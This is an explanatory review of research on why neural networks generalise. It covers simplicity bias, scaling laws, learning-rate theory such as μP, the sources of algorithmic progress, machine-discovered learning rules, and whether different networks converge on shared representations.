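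| Residual connection | Adds a layer's input to its output | Falls to some of the lowest levels |
| Multiplication of activities, as in transformers | Lets one signal scale another | Rises |
| More units per layer | Widens the network | None |

ReLU and tanh are *activation functions*, the fixed functions that units apply to their weighted sums. Unlike with tanh, multiplying ReLU's input by ten also multiplies its output by ten. Larger weights therefore scale up a ReLU network's output without making it more irregular.

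Teney and colleagues also built a network that favours no frequency of oscillation over another. With random weights, its output looks like television static. Gradient descent can train this network, but the result is practically useless for predicting new cases. In another test, they took an architecture that favours simple functions and started it with weights that computed a complex one. Training still didn't lead to a complex solution. Both results suggest that the architecture matters more than the starting weights, and that gradient descent can't produce a preference for simple functions by itself.

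*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) examines the idea that networks generalise because good solutions take up most of the space of possible weights. It argues that good solutions take up that much space only when the target is simple, since simple functions are the ones that many settings of the weights compute. For a simple target, a few random guesses at the weights may be enough to find a function that fits.

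These results don't rule out a contribution from gradient descent. Teney and colleagues used mostly small networks and say their results leave room for effects of training. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training algorithm adds. Training may therefore explain much of why the best networks generalise so well, even if the architecture explains why networks generalise at all.

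### When the preference gets in the way

If designers can choose which functions a network prefers, they might do better with a different preference. Teney and colleagues trained networks to decide whether the sum of several whole numbers, divided by M, leaves a remainder of at most half of M. ReLU networks learned the task when M was 10, where the answer changes slowly as the sum grows, but when M was 7 or 4 they fitted the training examples perfectly and failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions after the researchers tuned how strongly those functions bend.

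A follow-up by Teney and three co-authors, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, had a computer design the activation function, represented as about 50 points joined by straight lines. The computer repeatedly trained a new network with the current function, then moved the points to reduce the network's error on examples it had not trained on. The researchers then fixed the function and trained more networks with it in the usual way.

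The designed functions barely improved image classification. Starting from ReLU, the procedure arrived at a smooth version of it that engineers already use widely. This suggests that engineers had already found a nearly ideal activation function for these tasks by trial and error, at least among similar functions.

The designed functions clearly helped when networks had to give the digit in a picture as a number on a scale. A 3 and an 8 look alike but are five apart, so the output has to change abruptly between similar pictures. More accurate networks also computed more complex functions on this task, but not in classification.

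Functions fitted to tables often need to change abruptly too, since electricity demand, for example, can change sharply from Friday to Saturday. On 16 collections of tabular data, standard ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. Networks with designed activation functions closed this gap, and a version with a separate activation function for each column sometimes beat the trees. The best level of complexity varied between tables, and ReLU networks did well on some. These results are compatible with Goldblum and colleagues' success in applying image networks to tables, because a preference for simplicity can do far better than guessing even when a different preference would suit a particular table better.

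A simple solution can also be wrong. In another test, each training picture contained a handwritten digit and a photograph, and either was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit. When the digit was random and only the photograph was informative, they scored 10%, the same as guessing among ten labels. An activation function designed for the photographs made networks use them more, but with enough training they went back to relying mainly on the digits. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that designers should distrust simple solutions to problems that have resisted decades of work, because such solutions probably rely on accidents of the training data.

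The largest measured gains came from arithmetic and similar tasks. On addition that wraps around at 27, networks with a designed activation function learned about ten times faster than ReLU networks. Networks with a single function designed for 22 such tasks together averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU networks.

The networks in these experiments were small and shallow, and the designed activation functions were fitted to their tasks, so the gains may not carry over to larger systems. But the results count against the idea that one degree of simplicity suits every problem. They are weaker evidence against a short general learner, because the procedure that designs the activation functions is short and works for all of these tasks.

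### Language models

In transformers, attention raises complexity by multiplying signals together, while layer normalisation and residual connections lower it. Teney and colleagues confirmed Goldblum and colleagues' finding that untrained copies of GPT-2 favour simple sequences. Replacing the model's usual activation function with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while using tanh or a sine wave made them more complex, as in the smaller networks.

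*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews several studies of the same preference after training. Transformers favour simple functions more than LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. Models similar to BERT, an early language model from Google, learn simple functions first and more complex ones later. Another study found that transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits their training data, when programs are written in RASP, a small programming language designed to match what transformers can compute.

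Transformers also have difficulty learning *sensitive* functions, whose output often changes when a single input changes. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin explain this by the shape of the loss. A slight change to the weights of a transformer that computes such a function makes its answers wrong, so training has trouble finding and keeping the solution.

### Simple by which measure

The most sensitive function is parity, which is 1 if the number of ones in the input is odd and 0 if it is even. Changing any single bit of the input changes the output. A very short program can compute parity, so Solomonoff's predictor would learn it quickly. But parity may be harder for a standard network to learn than a rule that takes longer to write but changes more gradually.

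Networks therefore don't prefer short programs as such. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their measures of complexity mostly agreed but differed in which regularities they could detect, and they did not settle which measure best fits the real world. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) also questions whether the functions that are simple for a network are those that a few logical rules can describe.

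*Solomonoff induction* extends its objection to the "gold standard" to this research. It argues that there is no value in treating Mingard and colleagues' prior as a stand-in for Solomonoff's, because every predictor that a computer can run favours short descriptions in *some* language. This is a good reason to be careful with the comparison, but the experiments are still informative. The researchers used standard measures that they had not designed around the networks, and the network that produced static shows that an architecture can fail the test.

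### Simple functions and tangled mechanisms

All of these measures depend only on what a network outputs, not on how it computes the output. Suppose a network has to output the first of three binary inputs, x₁. It could use one unit that passes x₁ along. It could also use three units that compute x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃, then add the first two results, subtract the third and halve the total. Both networks compute the same function, but each of the three units in the second responds to two inputs, so none of them represents x₁ alone.

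A random network that always outputs 0 is an extreme case. It computes the simplest possible function, but its 2,001 parameters have no pattern. Simple functions are common among random networks because many different weight settings produce them, and nearly all of those settings are disordered. The preference for simple functions is therefore no reason to expect readable mechanisms.

Training might add such a reason, because engineers often penalise large weights, usually by adding up their squares. With weights of 1 going into each unit, the single-unit network above has a penalty of 2 and the three-unit network has a penalty of 6.75, so the penalty favours the mechanism that is easier to read. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues more generally that keeping weights small is already a strong preference for short programs. But a short program can still be hard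 to follow, as Fortnow's smallest circuit shows, and Gross and colleagues found noise-like parts they could not explain even in the small trained models they studied.

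## Whether the principles of learning can be found

Engineers mostly used trial and error to find networks that favour simple functions. Jamie Simon and thirteen co-authors expect mathematics to replace much of this guesswork. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they predict a theory of how training changes a network's weights, representations and errors. They call it *learning mechanics*, after the branch of physics that studies how forces move objects.

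Some researchers are hopeful that the principles of learning can be found, partly because they know the exact equation for every training step and can record every weight, whereas physicists usually have to infer their equations from observations. The obstacle is that billions of weights interact and nobody has a simple description of the data.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues draw on five kinds of research. Mathematicians have solved some simplified networks exactly, and have found that others become simpler as they approach infinite size. Experiments have found short laws for quantities such as the loss. Researchers increasingly understand *hyperparameters*, the settings an engineer chooses before training. Very different networks also often behave alike.

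One solvable network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Suppose the right answer is s times the input. If both weights start out small and equal, and training moves them in tiny steps, their product u grows at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Starting from u = 0.01, the network has half learned a pattern of strength 4 after 0.75 units of time, and a pattern of strength 1 after 2.3 units. A network with one weight instead of two would half learn either pattern after about 0.69 units. The extra layer therefore makes the network learn strong patterns first. In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that the training of larger networks without activation functions can be split into many such equations, given certain assumptions about the data and starting weights. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complex ones.

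Imagining an infinite network is useful for the same reason as imagining infinitely many particles when deriving the gas laws. Whether an infinitely wide network learns new representations depends on how strongly the designer scales down its output. With mild scaling, the weights barely move and the network keeps its initial representations, but with stronger scaling the weights have to move further and the network learns new ones.

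One short law involves the *learning rate*, the hyperparameter that sets how far each step moves the weights. If a weight is some distance from the bottom of a bowl-shaped valley with curvature h, a step with learning rate η multiplies that distance by 1 − ηh. If η is 0.1 and h is 15, the factor is −0.5, so the weight overshoots but ends up closer to the bottom. If h is 25, the factor is −1.5, and every step lands further away. The weight moves further away whenever h is above 2/η, which here is 20. When researchers train networks on the whole dataset at every step, the steepest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Theorists can explain why it stops rising, but not yet why it rises in realistic networks.

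Convolutional networks and transformers do about equally well on images when they have the same computing power, data and training recipe, and there is some evidence that different networks also learn similar representations. Behaviour that many systems share can't depend on details that differ between them, so it may have a simple explanation. Still, the networks that mathematicians can solve are far simpler than a language model, and no single framework connects them.

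### Scaling laws

The law that developers use most predicts a language model's loss on new text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. Researchers find A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to many trained models.

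Suppose, for example, that E is 1.9, both exponents are 0.3, and the other two terms are each 0.4, so the loss is 2.7. Using ten times as many weights multiplies the first term by 10^(−0.3), or about half, which lowers the loss to 2.5. Another tenfold increase lowers it to 2.4. Without more text, the loss stays above 2.3 however large the network gets.

Training requires computing power roughly proportional to N × D. A developer with 100 times as much computing power could therefore use ten times as many weights and ten times as much text, which would halve both terms and lower the loss to 2.3. The model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 15 at a loss of 2.7, and about 1 in 10 at a loss of 2.3.

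Developers got this balance wrong at first. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised increasing the amount of text more slowly than the number of weights. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that both should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's work to its use of small models, its omission of some weights from the count, and a warm-up period at the start of training that was the same length for every model.

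The fits still differ. If a developer always chooses the best balance, the excess loss (the part above E) falls as a power of the amount of computation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent of 0.093. Another team that divided text into tokens in the same way got between 0.092 and 0.106. Hoffmann's exponent, measured with different text and tokens, was 0.154. Halving the excess loss takes about 90 times as much computation with Hoffmann's exponent and about 1,700 times as much with Gundlach's.

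Researchers have proposed several explanations for these laws, most based on patterns in the data, but none can reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings before anyone trains a model. Simon and colleagues compare the situation to early physics, when Kepler and Boyle found laws that others later explained.

### Moving settings from small networks to large ones

Theory has been more useful for choosing the learning rate. The best learning rate for a narrow network is usually too high for a wide one. Suppose every input to a unit is 1, and one training step raises each of the unit's weights by 0.004. With 256 inputs, the unit's weighted sum rises by about 1. With 4,096 inputs, it rises by about 16, which could undo much of what the network has learned. Dividing the learning rate by 16 brings the change back to about 1.

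Greg Yang and colleagues worked out such corrections systematically. They wrote the learning rate as

η = η₀ × (width)^c

where theory supplies c, which is −1 in this example, and an engineer only has to tune η₀. They found that any choice of exponents that keeps training useful and stable at infinite width has one of two results. Either the network keeps its initial representations, or it learns new ones. The scheme that allows it to learn new ones is called the maximal update parameterisation, or μP.

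In 2022, they tested μP by training transformers of several widths on a collection of Wikipedia text. With the usual scheme, the best learning rate fell as the networks got wider, but with μP it hardly changed. An engineer can therefore tune a narrow model that is cheap to train and use the same η₀ for a wider one that is very expensive to train. Others have since extended the approach to networks with more layers.

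The mathematics behind μP describes infinitely wide networks, and it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths. That depends on how quickly the best settings stabilise as a network grows. μP is still a good example of a principle that researchers derived and engineers then used.

Theory has had less success with optimisers, the procedures that turn measured errors into changes to the weights. Theoretical ideas inspired some recent ones, including SOAP and Muon, but nobody knows in general why some optimisers work better than others. *OmniOpt* (2026) compared many optimisers across several architectures and found that SOAP's ranking was the most stable and that Muon's depended on the architecture.

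### What the laws leave out

A scaling law predicts the average error over a huge number of tokens. If the loss falls from 2.5 to 2.4, the model may have learned to add, memorised more sums, or become better at spelling, and we can't tell which from the law. Similarly, μP helps an engineer decide how far the weights should move, but it doesn't predict what they will compute when training ends.

Simon and colleagues accept this limit. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes a dog from a cat using pixel values, which is why people train networks to do it. Simon and colleagues therefore leave questions about meaning to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology, while comparing their own work to physics.

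They think a theory of training could help interpretability research in two ways. It could establish when common assumptions hold, such as that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activity, or that only a small part of the network handles each concept. It could also explain why particular circuits form, much as evolution explains why animals have particular organs. So far this is mostly a hope, because researchers have not agreed on a mathematical definition of the "features" they look for.

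Simon and colleagues also answer five objections. To the objection that theorists have already tried for decades, they reply that successful networks are recent, experiments on them are quick, and major sciences usually take decades to develop. They concede that a complete theory of language models is a long way off, but say partial theories are already useful, and cite μP as an example. To critics who say only a model's high-level behaviour matters, they reply that people will need to study models at several levels, including a "psychology" of the models' abilities and goals.

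Another objection is that researchers need a theory of data rather than of networks. Simon and colleagues want a theory of both. This objection may be the most serious of the five, because the exponents in scaling laws seem to depend largely on the data. If the data have no short description, there may be no short derivation of the exponents.

Finally, AI systems might work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues expect people and AI to work on it together for some time, and argue that human overseers will need a theory they can follow. In *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), the leading models already beat human experts at predicting which of three training set-ups would work best. The models were right 85% to 87% of the time when only the optimiser differed, but 58% to 61% of the time when only the architecture differed. GPT-6 Astra scored 38% on the architecture questions, barely better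 than guessing.

### Where past progress came from

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether better learning rules come from a few principles or from many small improvements, and the history of AI gives some evidence on this question. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that by 2023 developers needed 1/22,000 as much computing power as in 2012 to train a language model to the same standard.

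Gundlach and colleagues investigated where this gain came from. They trained small models, removed later improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing power the models then needed. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. The separate savings, including the one from switching from LSTMs to transformers, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together saved only a factor of 7.9 because their benefits overlapped.

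But the gain grew with the size of the models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Estimated saving in 2023 | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
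| From Kaplan's balance of weights and text to Hoffmann's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

Together these come to about 3,360. The remaining factor of 6.5 might come from better data, better ways to divide text into tokens, or many small improvements.

These results suggest that a few large ideas produced most of the gain, but they should be treated with caution. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises the extrapolation, which covers about five orders of magnitude. The largest LSTM had only 20.5 million weights, and more careful tuning might have helped it. Gundlach and colleagues did find that the two largest changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25% larger or smaller. But they used formulas to calculate the saving from Hoffmann's balance, and it is unclear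 how many developers used Kaplan's. The transformer also combines several ideas, such as attention and residual connections, some of which were already used in other networks, so counting it as one idea makes progress look more concentrated.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this dependence on scale. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power used for training, and suppose capability is

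C = min(A, T) × T

When A = 100 and T = 10, capability is 100, and better algorithms don't increase it. If T rises to 1,000, capability is 100,000, and doubling A doubles it. In this model, even a very good learning rule would be useless to someone without the computing power to use it. The paper also suggests that the pattern may partly reflect demand, because researchers whose budgets keep growing look for methods that suit large budgets.

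Such methods are also hard to recognise, because an idea that matters a great deal at large scale may seem to help only slightly, or even to do harm, in a small experiment. Someone who discovered an important principle of learning on a single computer might therefore discard it.

Training data may be a larger source of progress than the learning rule. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the gains came from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by pairing public training recipes with public text collections, both from several years between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on the combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

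Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Much of it let developers train far larger networks without training breaking down, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure. Small models may also benefit more from carefully filtered text, because they have less room to store useless material. Epoch AI thinks better data and a few ideas that work best at scale were both important, but neither clearly accounts for the whole gain.

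### Learning rules found by machine search

If people find good learning rules mainly by trial and error, a computer can run some of the trials. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used a computer search to find an optimiser called Lion. For each weight, Lion stores a running average of past gradients, called the *momentum*. (The gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases.) At each step, Lion adds nine tenths of the momentum to one tenth of the current gradient. It lowers the weight by a fixed amount if the sum is positive and raises it by the same amount if the sum is negative.

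For example, if the momentum is 0.02 and the gradient is −0.1, the result is 0.018 − 0.01 = 0.008, so the weight goes down. A result of 800 would lower it by the same amount. Lion then moves the momentum one hundredth of the way towards the gradient, to 0.0188. Apart from an adjustment that shrinks every weight slightly, this is the whole rule, and it fits in a few lines of code.

The search began with AdamW, the standard optimiser. A computer kept a population of 1,000 programs, repeatedly copied one of the better ones, and randomly inserted, deleted or changed a line. It tested each new program by training a small model with it. The whole search used about 3,000 chip-days of processing, spread across many chips. Starting from a human-designed optimiser mattered, because a random search through more than two million programs found nothing as good as AdamW.

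People also did much of the work to make the result readable. On average, about 70% of the lines in the evolved programs had no effect. A computer removed these lines, but the version that led to Lion still contained an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine. Chen and colleagues found that they could delete both without harm, and that three other lines amounted to taking a sign. They also tested promising programs on much larger tasks, because many did well only on the small tasks used in the search.

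Lion raised the accuracy of some image models by up to two percentage points, and in one comparison it matched AdamW with a fifth of the computing power. On some large collections of text it was not significantly better. Nobody has fully explained why Lion works, though its steps are easy to follow. Chen and colleagues suspect that using only the sign adds noise that helps the network deal with new cases. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate search that also arrived at updates based on signs. This is some evidence that the idea is sound, although the search used training runs of only 500 steps.

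Oh et al. (2025) found a very different kind of rule for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Researchers normally write an equation that determines how such a system, called an agent, should change after each experience. In their method, DiscoRL, a second neural network replaces this equation. It receives the agent's rewards and predictions and produces the loss that the agent is trained to reduce. The researchers don't specify what some of these predictions should be about.

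The second network starts with random weights, so at first it is useless as a rule. Many agents use it to learn in different environments, and the researchers calculate how a small change to its weights would have improved the agents' performance. They then make that change and repeat. One version, developed on 57 Atari games, also worked in other sets of games it had not encountered. A version developed on 103 environments was stronger. On several difficult tests, both matched or outperformed rules that people designed. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had already described a rule of this kind that was developed only on toy problems but worked to some extent on Atari games.

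Chen and colleagues chose to search for programs partly because people can analyse them more easily than neural networks, and partly because earlier neural-network optimisers often failed on larger tasks. DiscoRL weakens the second reason, since it also worked for agents with far more weights than those used to develop it. But it has not shown that such a rule could train a language model.

The two searches show that people can discover a learning rule without being able to understand it. Humans wrote the code that produced DiscoRL, but the rule itself is a set of trained weights, so researchers have to study it like any other trained model. Oh and colleagues found that some of the predictions are about large upcoming rewards and others are about how varied the agent's own choices will be. This helps explain what information the rule uses, but not how it uses that information to change the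 agent. The rule improved as the researchers added more varied environments, so further searches of this kind will probably produce better rules, but there is no reason to expect those rules to be easier to understand.

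## Whether different networks learn the same structure

If capable networks all learn much the same structure, explanations of one should carry over to the others, and researchers would not have to start again with each network. That structure might also reflect the world, because the world is one of the few things that networks with different designs and training data have in common.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

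*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this comparison, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and larger networks come closer to representing the objects that cast them.

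A network represents each input as a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. The numbers mean different things in different networks, so Huh and colleagues compare which inputs lie close together. They find each input's ten nearest neighbours in each network, calculate the share that the two networks have in common, and average this over all inputs to get a score from 0 to 1.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of a standard set of tasks had more similar representations, while weak models differed from one another in many ways. They also gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models only the captions. For each item, they compared its nearest neighbours, the other items a model represented most similarly. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision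 models. But the score reached only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two neighbours in ten matched, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance for 1,024 pictures.

One explanation Huh and colleagues give for why different networks learn similar representations is that few representations suit many tasks at once, and larger networks are better at finding them. Another is simplicity bias. A larger network can fit the same data in more ways, but if it is also more strongly biased toward simple functions, large networks should settle on similar solutions. Huh and colleagues add that the shared representation might be fairly simple if the laws of nature are.

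This last argument is weaker than it looks, because networks that compute the same simple function can still represent their inputs differently. Short laws also don't imply a small model, as the Game of Life shows.

Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world. This world consists of separate events, and each has exactly one picture and one description. A network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. The best such network gives observations a and b a similarity, up to a constant, of

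log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

where P(a) is how often a occurs overall and P(a | b) is how often it occurs near b. Suppose breaking waves make up 1% of all events but 50% of the events near a gull's cry. The similarity is ln(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9, for a network that sees pictures and for one that reads descriptions, because the frequencies are the same in both.

Huh and colleagues ran a small test of this idea with colours. They worked out which colours are similar from how often they occur near each other in photographs, and compared the result with the representations of language models trained on text. Both sets of similarities roughly matched human colour perception.

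Real pictures and sentences don't correspond so neatly. A photograph can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example, and captions leave out much of what is visible in an eclipse. More detailed captions increased the agreement between language and vision models, so missing information probably explains part of the gap. Huh and colleagues also concede that some of the convergence may come from researchers favouring similar designs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers still disagree about what the networks are supposed to be converging to.

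### Neighbours and distances

Two networks can agree about neighbours and still arrange their inputs very differently. Suppose each network places five pictures along a line.

| Network | Cat | Dog | Horse | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 3 | −5 | −4 |

In both networks, the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, as are the car and the lorry, and the horse is nearest to the dog. A score based only on each item's single nearest neighbour is therefore a perfect 1. But the car is closer to the horse than to the cat in network A (7 versus 10), while in network B it is closer to the cat (5 versus 8).

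Other measures use all the distances. A common one is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which also runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale. For points on a line, the standard version is the square of the correlation between the two sets of positions, which is 0.71 here. The recent dispute is mostly about whether networks agree only on which points are neighbours, as in this example, or on the whole arrangement.

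### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that large networks can look alike simply because they are large. Wider networks represent each input with more numbers, and random points in a space with very many dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart. Two unrelated sets of 1,024 random points, with 8,192 numbers per point, would have a CKA of about 0.89, but their agreement on each point's ten nearest neighbours would be only about 0.01.

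Depth also distorts these comparisons. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions among the pictures and recalculating the best match. They repeat this many times to find a threshold τ that scores from shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. A score s then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

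Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. The models did not agree on distances, even between inputs that were close together. The researchers propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the whole arrangement.

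Shi, Han and colleagues (October 2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove or reverse a trend. The layer with the highest chance score tends to set the threshold, and it may not be the layer with the best match.

Suppose the best match is 0.5 for a small model and 0.6 for a large one, and the layers that produce these matches each have a threshold of 0.2. Correcting each match with its own threshold gives scores of 0.375 and 0.5, so agreement grows with size. But if a different layer of the large model raises the overall threshold to 0.5, the large model's score drops to 0.2 and agreement seems to shrink as size increases.

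In the first generation of Meta's LLaMA models, the correction reversed the trend in CKA with model size, from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared layers at a fixed position, halfway through the network or at the end, the trend kept its direction after correction. Gröger and colleagues therefore haven't ruled out convergence of the whole arrangement, but nobody has established it.

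Neighbour agreement also depends on the test. Shi and colleagues discuss a study by Koepke and colleagues, which found that agreement on a fixed number of neighbours collapses when the models are tested on far more inputs. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 pictures but the closest 0.001% of a million, so the ten neighbours of a dog picture might show assorted animals in the small collection and nearly identical dogs in the large one. Agreement stays much more stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection, so models seem to agree more about broad similarities than about fine ones.

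### Links without lengths

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that earlier comparisons had mixed up two questions. The first is whether networks agree locally or across the whole collection of inputs. The second is whether they agree on which inputs belong together or on the exact distances between them.

To measure large-scale agreement without using distances directly, they connected all the inputs for each network with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree. In the five-picture example, the two trees share three of their four links, which join the cat to the dog, the dog to the horse, and the car to the lorry. The fourth link joins the horse to the car in network A's tree and the cat to the lorry in network B's.

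Across the same 204 pairs of models, the trees always shared more links than chance would produce, and the overlap generally grew with model size. From this, You and colleagues conclude that networks also converge on large-scale structure. But the tree scores closely track the neighbour scores, with a rank correlation of 0.968. Shi and colleagues explain that this happens because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Such links make up about 88% of those that the models' trees share. The trees also share more of the other links than chance would produce, but that overlap has not been shown to grow with model size, so the trees add little evidence of large-scale convergence.

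You and colleagues then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the two models. Under a moderate penalty, where a 10% difference removes about 60% of a link's weight, agreement fell to 35–39% of its original level. Under a stricter penalty, where a 1% difference removes a similar share, it fell to about 6%. Agreement also grew less with model size as the penalty became stricter, which is more informative than the drop itself because such strict penalties would lower almost any score.

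Networks can learn the same relations but represent them with different distances. Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simple model, two learners with different training objectives can rank all distances in the same order even though one compresses the long ones. With one choice of settings, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 in one network become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73 in the other. This would lower CKA without changing any neighbours. But some of their experiments on trained networks contradicted predictions of the theory, so it can't yet explain the disagreement in real models.

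### Untrained language models

Similar representations are evidence of shared learning only if training makes networks more alike. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that training made language models less alike. They tested 16 models from eight families, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. For the 14 smaller models, the average CKA similarity between two models was 0.612 after training, compared with 0.864 when their weights were random.

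They didn't correct CKA for chance in the way Gröger and colleagues recommend, so width may inflate both numbers. But agreement on five nearest neighbours, which chance affects much less, also fell from 0.592 in untrained models to 0.435 in trained ones. Untrained models have learned nothing, so the similarity between them must come from the architecture and the text of the problems. The problems came from four collections with different formats, and the formats alone may have been enough to group them.

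This makes similarity between language models weaker evidence that they have learned to represent the same reality. It affects the comparison of vision and language models less, because those models receive different inputs and have less in common before training.

Usama and Chang also divided each model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that findings about how one model processes its input should carry over to others, but findings about how it reaches an answer probably won't. Given the low score, researchers can't assume that the models share a method. The score doesn't prove that they reason differently, though, since CKA can fall when two networks differ only in how they scale distances.

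Surprisingly, the models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to resemble one another. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results. The scores also come from groups of at most about 200 problems, and small groups inflate CKA.

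### One skull, two networks

The strongest demonstration that networks can behave identically but have different mechanisms uses much smaller networks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. The output of any unit inside the network can be drawn the same way, which lets researchers see what that unit contributes.

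Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the site randomly changed the parents' networks to produce the next 15. The networks started small and grew over many generations. Visitors followed whatever looked interesting, without a fixed target. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but random initial weights, to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

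In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network contains a patchwork of irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only in the last layer. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity in separate pieces, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent.

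Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time in each network. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, and another made the skull wink. Most other changes also left a recognisable skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to print, but they say these are representative and published the complete set. They found similar results for two other pictures, and for trained networks that used only the standard ReLU units.

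A simpler picture shows how this can happen. Suppose the brightness of a pixel should equal its distance from the vertical centre line, |x|. One network computes |x| in a single unit and multiplies it by a weight w. Another computes

w₁ × max(x, 0) + w₂ × max(−x, 0)

With every weight set to 1, the networks produce the same picture. Doubling w brightens both sides equally, but doubling w₁ brightens only the right side. In the network with two weights, the picture is symmetric only because w₁ happens to equal w₂.

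Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning matters most. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything like a face, so later features built on it. Gradient descent trained the network on the finished picture from the start. In an earlier study, the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder produced larger networks when researchers gave it a target picture than when they let people explore. This suggests that a fixed target may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

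They also distinguish a good representation from a short one. The shortest network that draws the skull might have no separate control for the mouth, because the mouth never moves in a still picture. So compression alone would not guarantee the kind of structure that lets a person understand or adapt a network.

### From a skull to a language model

Kumar and colleagues compare the whole image to everything a language model can do. Each pixel stands for one question, and its colour stands for the answer. On this analogy, a language model could answer every question correctly and still be disorganised inside.

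Most of their evidence from larger models is of skills that work in one setting and fail in another. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but when they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three trials. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. They also cite research that found a model using different circuits for the same task.

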